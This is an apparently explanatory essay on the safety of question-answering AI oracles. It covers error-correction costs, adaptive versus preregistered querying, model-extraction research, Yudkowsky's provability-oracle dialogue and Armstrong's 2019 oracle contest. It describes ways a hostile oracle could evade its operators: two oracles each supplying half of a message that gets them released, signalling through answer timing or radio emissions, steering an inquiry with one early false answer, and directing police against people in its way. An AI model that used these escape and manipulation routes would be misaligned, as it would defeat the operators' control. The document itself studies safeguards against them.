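One wrong answer can spoil a whole reconstruction. If an oracle is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 300 answers are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even at 99.9% accuracy, 8,500 answers would all be correct about once in 5,000 attempts.

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If the oracle is right 90% of the time and the officer asks each of 300 questions 15 times, she makes 4,500 queries, and the chance that at least one majority answer is wrong falls to about 1%. For 8,500 questions, she needs about 21 repetitions, or nearly 180,000 queries, for roughly the same reliability. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the total number of queries stays manageable for a program, though not for a person.

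Sometimes no cleverer method can avoid this logarithmic factor. Marcussen, Mossel and Sandon (2026), in *Recovering Assignments with One-Sided Noise*, consider a hidden string of n binary digits, half of them ones. A query about a zero always returns 0, but a query about a one returns 1 only half the time. Counting the possible strings suggests that about n queries might be enough. Marcussen and colleagues prove that for large n the questioner needs about

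(n/2)(log₂n + log₂(1/δ))

where δ is the chance of failure that she will accept. With n = 1,024 and δ = 1/16, this comes to about 7,200 queries, compared with 1,019 from counting. After seven queries about each digit, about four of the 512 ones will have returned 0 every time, and until they return a 1 nobody can tell them from zeros.

Repeating a question also helps only if each answer has an independent chance of error. Marcussen and colleagues study a second version in which each query concerns a group of digits and always gets the same answer, so the questioner has to combine evidence from different groups instead of asking again. The stateless Scientist AI predictor would also give the same answer to a repeated question. The officer would have to rephrase her question and hope that the predictor did not make the same mistake about every version.

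For some problems, the officer can detect errors from the oracle's answers alone. If the oracle accepts a prefix in the 300-variable formula and then rejects both ways of extending it, at least one of those answers is wrong, and she can go back. To detect this, she has to ask an extra question whenever the oracle rejects the first extension. She has no such test for a memo. Errors also add up when the scaffold writes from probabilities. If the distribution for each token is off by at most 0.001, measured by the largest error in the probability of any event, the distribution over 500-token texts can be off by as much as 0.5.

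### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

A reconstruction can also be accurate but unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. Every five-bit message is safe to read alone, but nobody has checked whether the 1,024 possible pairs are safe.

Suppose one of these pairs would lead the operators to release both oracles. If each oracle values release above any reward for a correct answer, one will supply the first half of the dangerous message and the other the second. They may not need to communicate if each is capable enough to work out which message the other will choose.

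Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to finish with one oracle before starting the next. The operators check the first five bits, reward the first oracle and shut it down, and only then run the second. The first oracle's reward is settled before anyone reads the two halves together, so it gains nothing by helping to bring about a release, and its best strategy is to give the correct first half.

Operators can build a long answer from short ones if they can check a partial answer. Suppose 32 laboratories have 32 freezers each, and one freezer is contaminated. The first oracle names a laboratory, and the staff test a mixed sample from all of its freezers. If the test finds contamination, the operators reward that oracle, shut it down and ask a second oracle which of the laboratory's freezers is contaminated.

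Suppose instead that the answer is the setting of a ten-switch lock, which opens only when all ten switches are right. Nobody can test the first five switches alone, so neither half can be rewarded until both are in, and the oracles again have an opportunity to collude.

Prefix search is generally more like the lock than the freezers. If the oracle answers yes when asked whether some solution begins with 1, the officer can confirm this only once she has a complete solution, which takes 299 more answers. She can confirm a no only by ruling out every assignment that begins with 1. With a memo, it is hard to say what verifying the fortieth token would mean. The remedy is therefore unavailable for most of the methods that rebuild long answers most efficiently.

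Including the prefix in every query keeps the pieces consistent, but it makes this worse in one respect because it shows the oracle its own earlier answers. A stateless oracle is designed to have no memory between queries, but the officer's notes provide one when they are included in the query, so the oracle can continue a message that it began 200 queries ago.

### Recovering the model behind the answers

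A questioner who gets enough answers to different questions may be able to work out the rule that produces them. She can then use the rule to answer questions without the oracle, and without the limits on the oracle's answers.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this can take for a simple statistical model. Logistic regression turns a list x of d numbers into the probability

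f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Rearranging gives

log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w·x + β

so every exact probability supplies one linear equation. The model has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries determine them all. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.269 for (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The left-hand sides are then about −1, 1 and −0.5, so β is −1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5. The questioner does not have to adapt her queries, and random ones will almost always do.

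Tramèr and colleagues tried this and related methods on models they had trained on two commercial services, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. When a model returned only the predicted class, they needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model. Some information can't be recovered from predicted classes alone. For example, doubling both w and β changes almost every probability the model returns but none of its yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5.

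Ten years later, mathematicians and computer scientists can recover some parts of a language model exactly, at least on paper. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, deal with an attention layer, the component that lets a language model weigh the tokens of its input against each other. The layer has H "heads" working in parallel, each with a matrix of d² numbers and a further list of d numbers, where d is the number of coordinates that describe a token. The questioner sees only a single number, the sum of what all the heads produce. Kim and Kim separate the heads by repeating one token m times after a slightly altered copy and watching how the output changes with m. Compared with the output for the token alone, the change is

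R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ / (m + rₕ)

where cₕ and rₕ are two unknown numbers for each head h. The values of R(m) for m from 1 to 2H determine them all, and further queries establish which numbers belong to the same head. In total, 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries recover every head that has a distinguishable effect on the output. For 8 heads and 512 coordinates, this is about 8.4 million queries.

The result assumes that the answers are exact real numbers. If they are slightly wrong, Kim and Kim can, under further conditions, bound the error in the recovered layer by a constant times the error in the answers. But the constant depends on the model, and they use a two-head example to show that no single constant works for all models. They also treat only one layer, either alone or followed by one simple step, whereas a deployed language model stacks many layers.

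In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) describe a language model by a table instead of by its internal structure. The table has a row for each possible opening of a text, a column for each continuation, and entries based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. If the table has low rank, every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. Their earlier work found that these tables are approximately low rank for many language models. They now prove that if the approximation is good enough, an algorithm can learn the whole model in polynomial time from queries that return the log-probabilities of every possible next token.

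Golowich and colleagues' proof needs the approximation error to shrink like one over a high power of the rank, but in their measurements it shrinks much more slowly, like one over the rank to the power 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a very small story-writing model well enough to produce more or less readable sentences. Golowich and colleagues also explain that choosing the queries lets a learner avoid an obstacle: even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that experts widely believe to be intractable for anyone who only sees random samples of its text.

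Questioners can learn some properties of a model without recovering all of it. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) starts from the fact that a matrix of enough complete output vectors usually has a rank equal to the width of the model's last hidden layer. The paper proposes hiding this width by altering the outputs slightly, but the changes must not make the model less useful.

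Researchers still dispute whether yes/no answers or class labels are enough to recover a deep network. Carlini and colleagues proposed a method for one common type of network and believed the method needed only a polynomial number of queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the number can grow exponentially with the network's depth, because some units stay active for almost every input and a questioner rarely sees what happens when they switch off. The paper also offers an algorithm that handles such units.

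The number of answers needed for exact copying has a simpler lower limit. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes. Sending that much data would take 80 billion yes/no answers.

A model's abilities may be much easier to copy than the model itself. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the untrained model. Many commercial services reveal scores only for the 5 or 20 most likely next tokens. Training on such partial scores recovered 12% of the gain, training on scores for the entire vocabulary recovered 56%, and training on the trained model's worked solutions recovered 96%.

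The student in this experiment began from the same base model as its teacher, which probably helped. Still, worked solutions are ordinary text, and a questioner can rebuild text from short answers. Rinberg and colleagues found that a large model's solutions to the same kind of problem averaged 195 tokens. Their unadapted shared model compressed scientific and mathematical text to 15% of its original size. At that rate, rebuilding one solution takes about 500 yes/no answers, and rebuilding 10,000 takes about five million.

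## Adaptive questioning compared with a fixed list

A questioner who reconstructs a long answer from short ones can choose each query based on earlier answers (adaptive questioning) or write the whole list in advance. Adaptive questioning can save anywhere from no queries to an enormous number, depending mostly on which questions the oracle accepts.

### When adaptivity saves questions

Suppose one of 1,024 stored samples, numbered from 0 to 1,023, is contaminated. If an officer may ask any yes-or-no question, she can identify the sample by asking about each of the ten binary digits of its number. She can write all ten questions in advance, and no adaptive method does better, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 samples.

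If the oracle accepts only threshold questions, such as "Is the number above 511?", an adaptive questioner still needs ten questions, halving the range each time. A fixed list needs all 1,023 thresholds. If the officer leaves out "Is it above 300?", for example, she can't tell sample 300 from sample 301.

A decision tree can represent either method. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (2021) defines one as a branching diagram with a permitted question at each fork, a branch for each answer and an item at each end. A fixed list puts the same question at every fork of the same depth, whereas with adaptive thresholds the second question is "above 767?" on one branch and "above 255?" on the other.

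Adaptivity can also lower the average number of questions when some items are more likely than others. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) starts from the Huffman code, which gives the best possible tree for any set of probabilities and needs fewer than H + 1 questions on average, where H is the entropy. The paper shows that questions of the form "Is it below c?" and "Is it c?" are enough to stay within H + 1. If one of 32 items has a 50% chance and the other 31 share the rest equally, the best tree takes about 3.48 questions on average, while asking for each binary digit of the item's number always takes five. But most of this saving comes from stopping early. An officer with a fixed list that begins "Is it the favourite?" and continues with the five digits needs 3.5 questions on average if she may stop after a yes to the first question.

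Adaptive questioning may have no advantage over a fixed list even when one answer can be false. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives the answer as 25, compared with 20 when every answer is true. For a fixed list, according to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), the problem is the same as constructing an error-correcting code, and a standard code also needs 25 questions. The questioner asks for the 20 binary digits, then asks five check questions, each about whether a particular group of digits contains an odd number of ones. Each possible lie produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the questioner can find and correct it.

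### Unrolling a decision tree

The officer can turn any adaptive policy of k yes/no questions into a fixed list by asking every question in its tree. The tree has one first question, at most two second questions, at most four third questions and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1

When the answers arrive, she starts at the first question and follows the branches they select, ignoring the answers to questions off her path. She reaches the same conclusion as the adaptive policy. Ten adaptive questions become at most 1,023 fixed ones, so the threshold example is the worst case. The 301 questions of the earlier prefix search could become about 4 × 10⁹⁰. Unrolling also requires an oracle whose answers don't depend on what came before, such as a stateless predictor.

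If the oracle accepts more complicated questions, the officer can avoid this disadvantage. She writes down her policy and asks, for each j from 1 to k, "If I followed this policy and received correct answers, what would the answer to my j-th question be?" These k questions form a fixed list and produce the same answers as the adaptive policy, but the oracle now has to work out which questions the policy would ask. Adaptivity therefore lets a questioner use simpler questions, but it does not let her exceed the limit on information per answer. Karakaya and Ercetin prove their own version of that limit for both adaptive and fixed queries.

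For some problems, fewer adaptive questions can also replace a fixed list. In *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity*, Buhrman and van Dam state the classical theorem for NP problems such as satisfiability. A polynomial-time program can solve a yes/no problem with k adaptive NP queries if and only if one can solve it with 2ᵏ − 1 fixed queries.

*On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP* (Buss and Hay, 1987) illustrates most of the idea with a proof. Suppose the foundation's decision depends, by some rule, on which of seven logical formulas are satisfiable. The officer could ask about all seven. Instead she asks whether at least four are satisfiable, which is also an NP question because four solutions would prove it. Two more such questions give the exact number, say five. She then asks whether there is a set of five satisfiable formulas for which the rule gives a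 yes if no others are satisfiable. Since exactly five are satisfiable, only one set can qualify, so the answer determines the decision after four questions in total. A finer argument by Beigel reduces this to three by tracking how often the decision would change as more formulas turned out to be satisfiable.

The officer learns the decision this way, but not which five formulas are satisfiable. Beigel proves that, unless P = NP, for every k there are functions with longer outputs that 2ᵏ fixed NP queries can compute but k adaptive queries to any oracle cannot. *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits* describes a function with only two output bits that three fixed queries can compute but two adaptive ones cannot, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false.

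### Questions that nobody can write yet

These comparisons assume that the questioner could write out her whole tree of questions in advance, but often she can't. If the oracle confirms that a pilot study failed because of its reagents, the officer may need to telephone the laboratory to find out which reagents it used before she can ask about them. Her next question depends on the call as well as the oracle's answer, so she has no written tree to convert into a fixed list.

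The same problem arises in ordinary research. Google points out in a blog post that every adaptive choice multiplies the analyses that could follow, so researchers often cannot describe the whole procedure ahead of time. It is easier to work out in advance what a program or an AI proposer would ask, because an engineer can run it on imagined answers, but the number of runs still doubles with each question. Rinberg and colleagues tested both batch and one-at-a-time questioning with language models, but the officer only needs to consider whether her later questions were written before the earlier ones were answered.

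### A system with memory

The Scientist AI predictor is stateless, but an adaptive officer can remember its earlier answers and use them to choose the next question. Together they can pursue a single line of inquiry through hundreds of queries.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) models an analysis as a series of steps, each of which receives the same unchanged dataset and the outputs of all earlier steps. The model also describes the officer's session if a predictor replaces the dataset. The predictor doesn't change, but after ten yes/no answers the session can be in any of 1,024 states, and it may continue differently from each. Testing the predictor on separate queries gives little information about those continuations.

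Much can depend on an early answer, as a small question tree shows. Suppose a laboratory's freezer failed in week 7 of an eight-week period, and the officer asks threshold questions to find out which week it was. She first asks "Did it fail after week 4?" and halves the remaining range with each question.

| False answer | Answers she receives | Her conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | after 4: yes; after 6: yes; after 7: no | Week 7 |
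| First | after 4: no; after 2: yes; after 3: yes | Week 4 |
| Second | after 4: yes; after 6: no; after 5: yes | Week 6 |
| Third | after 4: yes; after 6: yes; after 7: yes | Week 8 |

If the first answer is false, she blames the wrong week even though the other two answers are true. The answers look consistent because she never asks about weeks 5 to 7. In a tree ten questions deep, the first answer alone rules out 511 of the 1,022 questions that could follow.

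A false answer can do more damage when the branches concern different subjects. If the officer first asks whether the freezer failed by accident and gets a false no, she'll turn to the staff. She may then reasonably ask whether the night technician had a key, and a truthful yes will make an innocent person look guilty. A hostile oracle may not have to lie. If she asks whether the failure was "mainly" the laboratory's fault and either answer is defensible, it can choose the one that leads to the questions that suit its aims.

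Had she asked all seven threshold questions about the freezer as a fixed list, the same single lie would have produced

yes, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no

The freezer can't have failed after week 5 but not after week 4, and changing the fourth answer is the only single correction that makes the list consistent. She wouldn't notice a lie about a threshold right next to the true week, but it would move her conclusion by only one week.

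The extra questions provide this protection, though. A fixed list of three binary digits has none, and one false digit could move the conclusion by four weeks. An oracle that lies consistently can also defeat all seven thresholds by answering as if the freezer had failed in week 4. With a fixed list, however, the oracle cannot use one answer to stop the officer from asking the questions that might expose it.

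### Finding chance errors

An honest oracle that has learned from limited data can also mislead an adaptive questioner. Any finite sample contains patterns that arose by chance, and an adaptive questioner finds them much sooner than one using a fixed list.

Computer scientists study adaptive questioning under the name "adaptive data analysis." An analyst wants to know averages over a whole population, such as the share of research projects that succeed. The answering system has only n examples drawn at random from that population. The naive method is to return the average over those examples.

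For a fixed list, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that the necessary number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. A standard calculation gives

n ≥ ln(2m/β) / (2τ²)

for m queries, where τ is the largest acceptable error and β is the chance that any answer exceeds it. With both at 0.05, about 2,120 examples are enough for 1,000 queries and about 3,500 for a million.

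The calculation fails once a query depends on earlier answers from the same examples. Dwork and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose the foundation has records of 10,000 past projects, each with 10,000 irrelevant measurements that are pure noise around zero. For each measurement, the officer asks whether its average in the records is positive. She then builds a score that adds the measurements with a positive average and subtracts the others, scaled to keep the score's overall variability fixed, and asks for its average. The expected answer is

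√(2d / (πn)) ≈ 0.80

where d is the number of measurements and n is the number of projects. The true average is zero. If she had chosen the pluses and minuses in advance, the answer would typically have been off by about 0.01.

Each answer to the officer's first 10,000 questions is a single bit that gives only the direction of a small chance error. Her final query, the only one that depends on earlier answers, adds those errors together. Restricting an oracle to yes or no therefore doesn't prevent the errors from adding up if the officer can ask enough questions.

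Dwork and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2015 paper. They generated random labels and 10,000 unrelated variables, then gave an analyst 10,000 examples for training and a holdout set of another 10,000 for checking. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but it could do no better than 50% on fresh data. The holdout result was misleading because the analyst had already used that set to choose the variables.

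The same thing happens outside simulations. In Kaggle's data analysis competitions, entrants repeatedly adjust their models after seeing scores on one test set. Dwork and colleagues (2014) report that final scores on an unused set frequently show considerable overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted to chance patterns in the first set.

### How much short answers and noise protect

Short answers help when there are few of them. The 2015 paper proves that if a question fixed in advance would mislead the analyst with probability β, a question chosen after k bits of answers misleads her with probability at most 2ᵏβ. The factor 2ᵏ comes from the same count as in unrolling, because k bits of answers can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next questions. With 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.05, β is about 4 × 10⁻²². The bound is still below one in a billion after 40 yes/no answers, but after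 72 it exceeds 1 and so no longer limits the probability of being misled.

If nearly every answer is a no, the analyst can ask far more questions. A thousand answers with at most three yeses have about 167 million possible sequences, or roughly 27 bits. SparseValidate, a method in the same paper, uses this by cutting off the analyst after a set number of yeses. A related method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training set with the result on the holdout set. It confirms the training result if the two are close, and otherwise returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the false 63%, although Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires.

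*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reduced the number of examples that the noise-based methods need and extended them to more kinds of statistics. According to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), efficient systems that add noise can answer about n² adaptive queries from n examples, and no efficient system can answer many more without special assumptions. Theorists still don't know the exact trade-off between accuracy and the number of examples (*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, 2026).

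Cohen and colleagues also describe an attack that defeats any deterministic system, which answers without noise. The attacker lists every dataset the system might hold and looks for a threshold query that splits the list, so that any acceptable answer rules out a large share of it. After roughly n log n such queries, the attacker knows the dataset and can ask a question that fits the dataset's examples and almost nothing else. The attack requires unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a deterministic system can do as well as a noisy one against an analyst with ordinary computing power.

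The Scientist AI predictor is deterministic in the relevant sense, because it gives the same number every time a query is repeated. These theorems don't directly describe it, since it does more than average its training examples and its users have limited computing power. But its errors also persist between queries, so an officer who keeps following up surprisingly favourable answers will tend to find the overestimates. I would treat the theorems more as a reason to distrust accuracy figures from fixed tests than as an estimate of how many queries the predictor can safely answer.

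### Committing to questions in advance

Scientists preregister a study by defining their data collection and analysis before they begin. An officer could do the same with an oracle by giving the board a list of her queries, the permitted answers, her stopping point and the action that follows from each result.

A fixed list prevents a false early answer from redirecting the inquiry. It also stops the questioner from rephrasing a question until she gets a yes, or ending the session when the results suit her. A review board can read every query before any reach the oracle. Because no query contains an earlier answer, operators can also send each one to a separate copy of the oracle, so a hostile system cannot see how much of a message it has already sent. Capable copies might still coordinate by predicting one another's answers, for example by each supplying half of a dangerous message.

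However, a fixed list doesn't limit how much the officer can learn. The earlier method for rebuilding a memo with a shared language model took about 1,500 adaptive questions, each of which halved the remaining part of a line of possible texts. She could instead ask for the first 1,500 binary digits of the memo's position on that line. This fixed list would recover a memo just as long, provided that the oracle could run her model and had one definite memo to describe.

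When the oracle accepts only simple questions, replacing k adaptive queries with a fixed list can require up to 2ᵏ − 1 queries, many of them about situations that never arise. A fixed list for the freezer inquiry would include "Given that somebody sabotaged it, was it the night technician?" even if nobody had. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would reject many such queries because their premises are so improbable. The officer would have no answer ready if an improbable premise turned out to be true.

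The officer can compromise by using several fixed lists in turn, writing each after seeing the answers to the previous one. In a method from Dwork and colleagues (2014), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but only logarithmically with the number of queries. Three rounds therefore need about three times as much data as one, and adding queries to each round raises the requirement only slightly. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that anyone who knows the number of rounds can calculate a limit on the error. The board could also review each new list before she uses it.

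A fixed list can still reflect the aims of the person who writes it. Suppose the foundation has two finalists, applications 7 and 12, and could compare them on 40 reasonable criteria. An honest oracle would prefer application 7 on 25 of these and application 12 on 15. An officer who favours application 12 and knows the field can choose ten criteria from the 15. She commits to them in advance, the oracle answers truthfully, and application 12 wins on all ten. It would have won on about four if the ten criteria had been chosen at random. Committing in advance does not prevent this, because her preference has already influenced the list. An AI proposer that had learned to favour certain outcomes could choose criteria in the same way.

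A list is also adaptive if its author has already questioned the same oracle. If the officer spent last month exploring the predictor's answers and writes her list today, the list is a second round of questions to a predictor with the same errors. In the example with 10,000 irrelevant measurements, one second-round query was enough to produce the false result. To know whether a list is independent of the oracle's earlier answers, the board would need a record of every earlier query by anyone who helped to write it.

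## Questions written by people

If people write all the questions, an oracle can help only with problems that someone has already stated. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explored this limitation in a thought experiment called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The operators choose a theorem, an AI system tries to prove it from these axioms, and the operators learn only whether it succeeded.

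### An oracle for theorems

Yudkowsky presents the idea as a conversation between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Bob first objects that if the engineers get the system's goals wrong, it may pursue something other than answering questions, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define precisely. He adds that the restriction makes the system less useful, because an AI that could act might protect people from dangerous AIs. An oracle could match this by explaining how to build a protective AI, but then it would be no easier to make safe than an AI that acts.

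Alice adds restrictions one at a time. She first puts the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob suggests it might influence the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. She runs it inside nested simulations and tells it nothing about its hardware, but it could still manipulate the person who reads its answers. If she hides the existence of humans, it may work out a lot from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and, when Bob points out it could signal by delaying its answers, fixes the response time too.

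Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice would ask which of two policies gives the world a better chance of coping with advanced AI. Bob replies that a hostile system could choose the policy that helps a later hostile AI, and nobody would know. So Alice limits the system to proving theorems that people have chosen. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might be safe.

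The verifier lets the operators trust a 1 even if the AI is hostile. They learn much less from a 0, because the theorem may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it.

Bob still complains that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and he asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead. But he says his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who study the mathematics of AI, almost never know exactly which theorem they want without knowing whether it is true, and then only for a week at most. The oracle would have put their field ahead by perhaps a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice proposes letting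 the system suggest theorems, and Bob objects that this would reopen a wide channel for influencing people.

Alice and Bob are partly judging by different standards. Bob wants something that prevents a catastrophe, but decades of progress in several fields would be a huge benefit by any ordinary standard. His estimate for his own field is also one researcher's impression of how a small group works without an oracle. People state few conjectures when testing one takes weeks. If an answer took a minute, a researcher could write twenty rough versions of a theorem in a morning and see which ones hold.

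She could also describe what she wants without having found it. The oracle could try to prove that there is a design of at most a million symbols with property P. Prefix search would then recover a design symbol by symbol, although a hostile system could steer the search by withholding proofs. But she would need an exact definition of P, and Bob's point still applies here, since finding the right definition may take most of the effort in a young field.

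### The 2019 contest

In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information from a restricted oracle without increasing the risk. He set aside $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Anyone could enter as often as they liked by commenting before the end of August. After reading some entries, he also required each one to state how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle would run once per episode and receive its reward by the end.

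Armstrong announced the winners almost a year later, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. Wei Dai's entry would ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Each permitted answer combines a location on Earth with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, carry out a more intrusive search if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime.

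The other winner, by the user William_S, concerns plans for building a safe AI. People list possible criticisms of a plan, and the oracle picks the one most worth thinking about. They spend a fixed time on that criticism and on another drawn at random, then reward the oracle if its choice was more useful.

The second list might have 32 items, and the people who wrote it would have read them all. The first would be far longer. If the police divided the Earth's land into ten-metre squares and allowed eight places to look in each, the oracle would have about 12 trillion possible answers, or 43 bits. Nobody could check them all, so the police would have to rely on each answer being only a place to search. A hostile oracle could still choose among real crimes and direct the police to one committed by someone who was in its way.

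In another of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle picks the best course of action from a list written by people. A user called cousin_it pointed out a problem. Suppose a hostile AI that would give the oracle the maximum reward is about to emerge. If one item on the list would stop that AI, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different one, even if every item looks sensible. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150, half the money for non-winning entries, for finding a related flaw in counterfactual oracles whose prediction periods overlap.

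Many entries failed for simpler reasons. In a reminder, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Armstrong complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and said that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. The thread in *Contest* contains about a dozen questions from one person, such as "Which global risk is neglected?", with no list of answers to choose from. "Can we trust you?" can be answered yes or no, but there is no independent way to check the answer. Another entrant offered a list of solutions to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations, and expected observations to contradict a false answer eventually, which is too late for an oracle whose reward is due by the end of an episode.

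The thread is weak evidence of how often people write bad questions, because the entrants were volunteers and Armstrong clarified the rules partway through. But it contains enough failed questions and replies explaining the failures for a reader to work out what a usable question needs.

### Questions that somebody can grade

One simple entry in *Contest* asks whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time. If the oracle says no, it gets nothing. If it says yes, it gets 1/p − 1 when the earthquake happens and −1 when it doesn't, where p is a threshold that the operators choose. An oracle that puts the chance of an earthquake at π expects

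π(1/p − 1) − (1 − π) = π/p − 1

from saying yes, which is positive only when π is greater than p. With p at 0.1, it should warn of any earthquake that it considers more than 10% likely. The operators can grade the answer from seismic records, and announcing it doesn't move the ground.

A question can be easy to grade and still reward the wrong thing. James Miller's entry in the contest would have the oracle name up to seven chemical elements or compounds and their proportions. The operators would try to develop a patentable material from them, auction the rights and reward the oracle according to the price. Donald Hobson replied that, to maximize its reward, the oracle should invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it from each other.

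Human judgement has a different weakness, which is that it can reward apparent insight over real insight. One entrant admitted this about an entry in which an oracle would pick the paragraph in a set of research proposals that most deserved further thought, and researchers would rate their own progress after about three months. Both winning low-bandwidth entries also depend on people's judgement, so Armstrong evidently didn't insist on full automation. The operators still have to decide in advance who will judge, on what evidence and by when.

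The foundation can settle this for its 32 applications with the random comparison project that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. The contest used a simple version of the reward, in which the oracle earns 1 if its choice does better than the random project and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judges always recognise the better project. The project ranked r-th beats 32 − r of the other 31, so choosing it earns an average of

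(32 − r)/31

The oracle would get this same reward if the foundation funded all 32 projects and ranked them, as in the earlier rule for shares. The foundation can therefore give the oracle the same incentive by funding only two projects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own version rewards the oracle for how much better its choice does than a random project, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose a random project is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. A safe project always scores 0.6, while a gamble has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. The safe project beats the random one 60% of the time and the gamble only 10%, so the simple version favours the safe project. But the safe project's average score is only 0.1 higher than the random project's, while the gamble's is 0.5 higher, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's version favours the gamble. The programme officer has to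 decide whether "most likely to succeed" means beating a random project most often or by the largest average margin.

### Answers that change the outcome

A usable question must also be top answer preserving, which can be illustrated with numbers from an experiment that Armstrong and O'Rourke ran with a counterfactual oracle. They invented 26 companies that would make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody heard a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Training reduced the oracle's error to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when somebody did.

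Suppose a low-bandwidth oracle must name the company that will make the most profit, and the operators publish the name along with the profit the company would have made without the announcement. Naming the best company raises its profit from 25 to 32.5. But naming the sixth best raises that company's profit from 20 to 26, while the best company, unnamed, makes only 25. Any of the top six would therefore be correct if named, so an oracle that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one could name any of them and earn 1.

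The operators can fix this by rewarding the oracle in proportion to the named company's profit, because then only naming the most profitable company earns the maximum reward. The companies, the list and the publicity are the same in both cases, so the reward rule alone determines whether the oracle has a choice.

The foundation's staff might work harder on the oracle's choice than on the random project, or the judges might favor the oracle's choice. One entrant in *Contest* dealt with this by hiding the oracle's ranking. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a program picks three at random without revealing their ranks. People carry out those three experiments, independent experts rank the results, and the oracle scores only if its order agrees with theirs. The program then releases the names of the oracle's top ten in random order.

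In this scheme, nobody can favour the oracle's choices because nobody knows them until the grading is over. The operators could run the three experiments before switching the oracle on. But choosing ten names from a million conveys about 178 bits, which is high for an oracle described as low-bandwidth. The foundation could use the same method on a smaller scale by hiding the oracle's choice from the judges and both project teams.

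### The best plan on the list

Even a well-designed reward can only get the oracle to pick the best item that people have listed. Suppose the officer writes n plans, each with a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best plan is worse than x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. From this, the average quality of the best plan is

n/(n + 1)

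or 0.97 for 32 plans. A plan chosen at random averages 0.5, so five bits from a perfect oracle improve her result a great deal. If she writes another 32 plans, the oracle needs one more bit and the average rises only to 0.985.

A quality of 1 in these figures is the best the officer is capable of, so they can overstate how close a short list comes to a complete one. If a plan worth 10 on the same scale exists and nobody has thought of it, the oracle can't pick it. Her plans may also be less varied than the formula assumes. If all 32 are small variations on four ideas, the best one's quality averages about 0.8.

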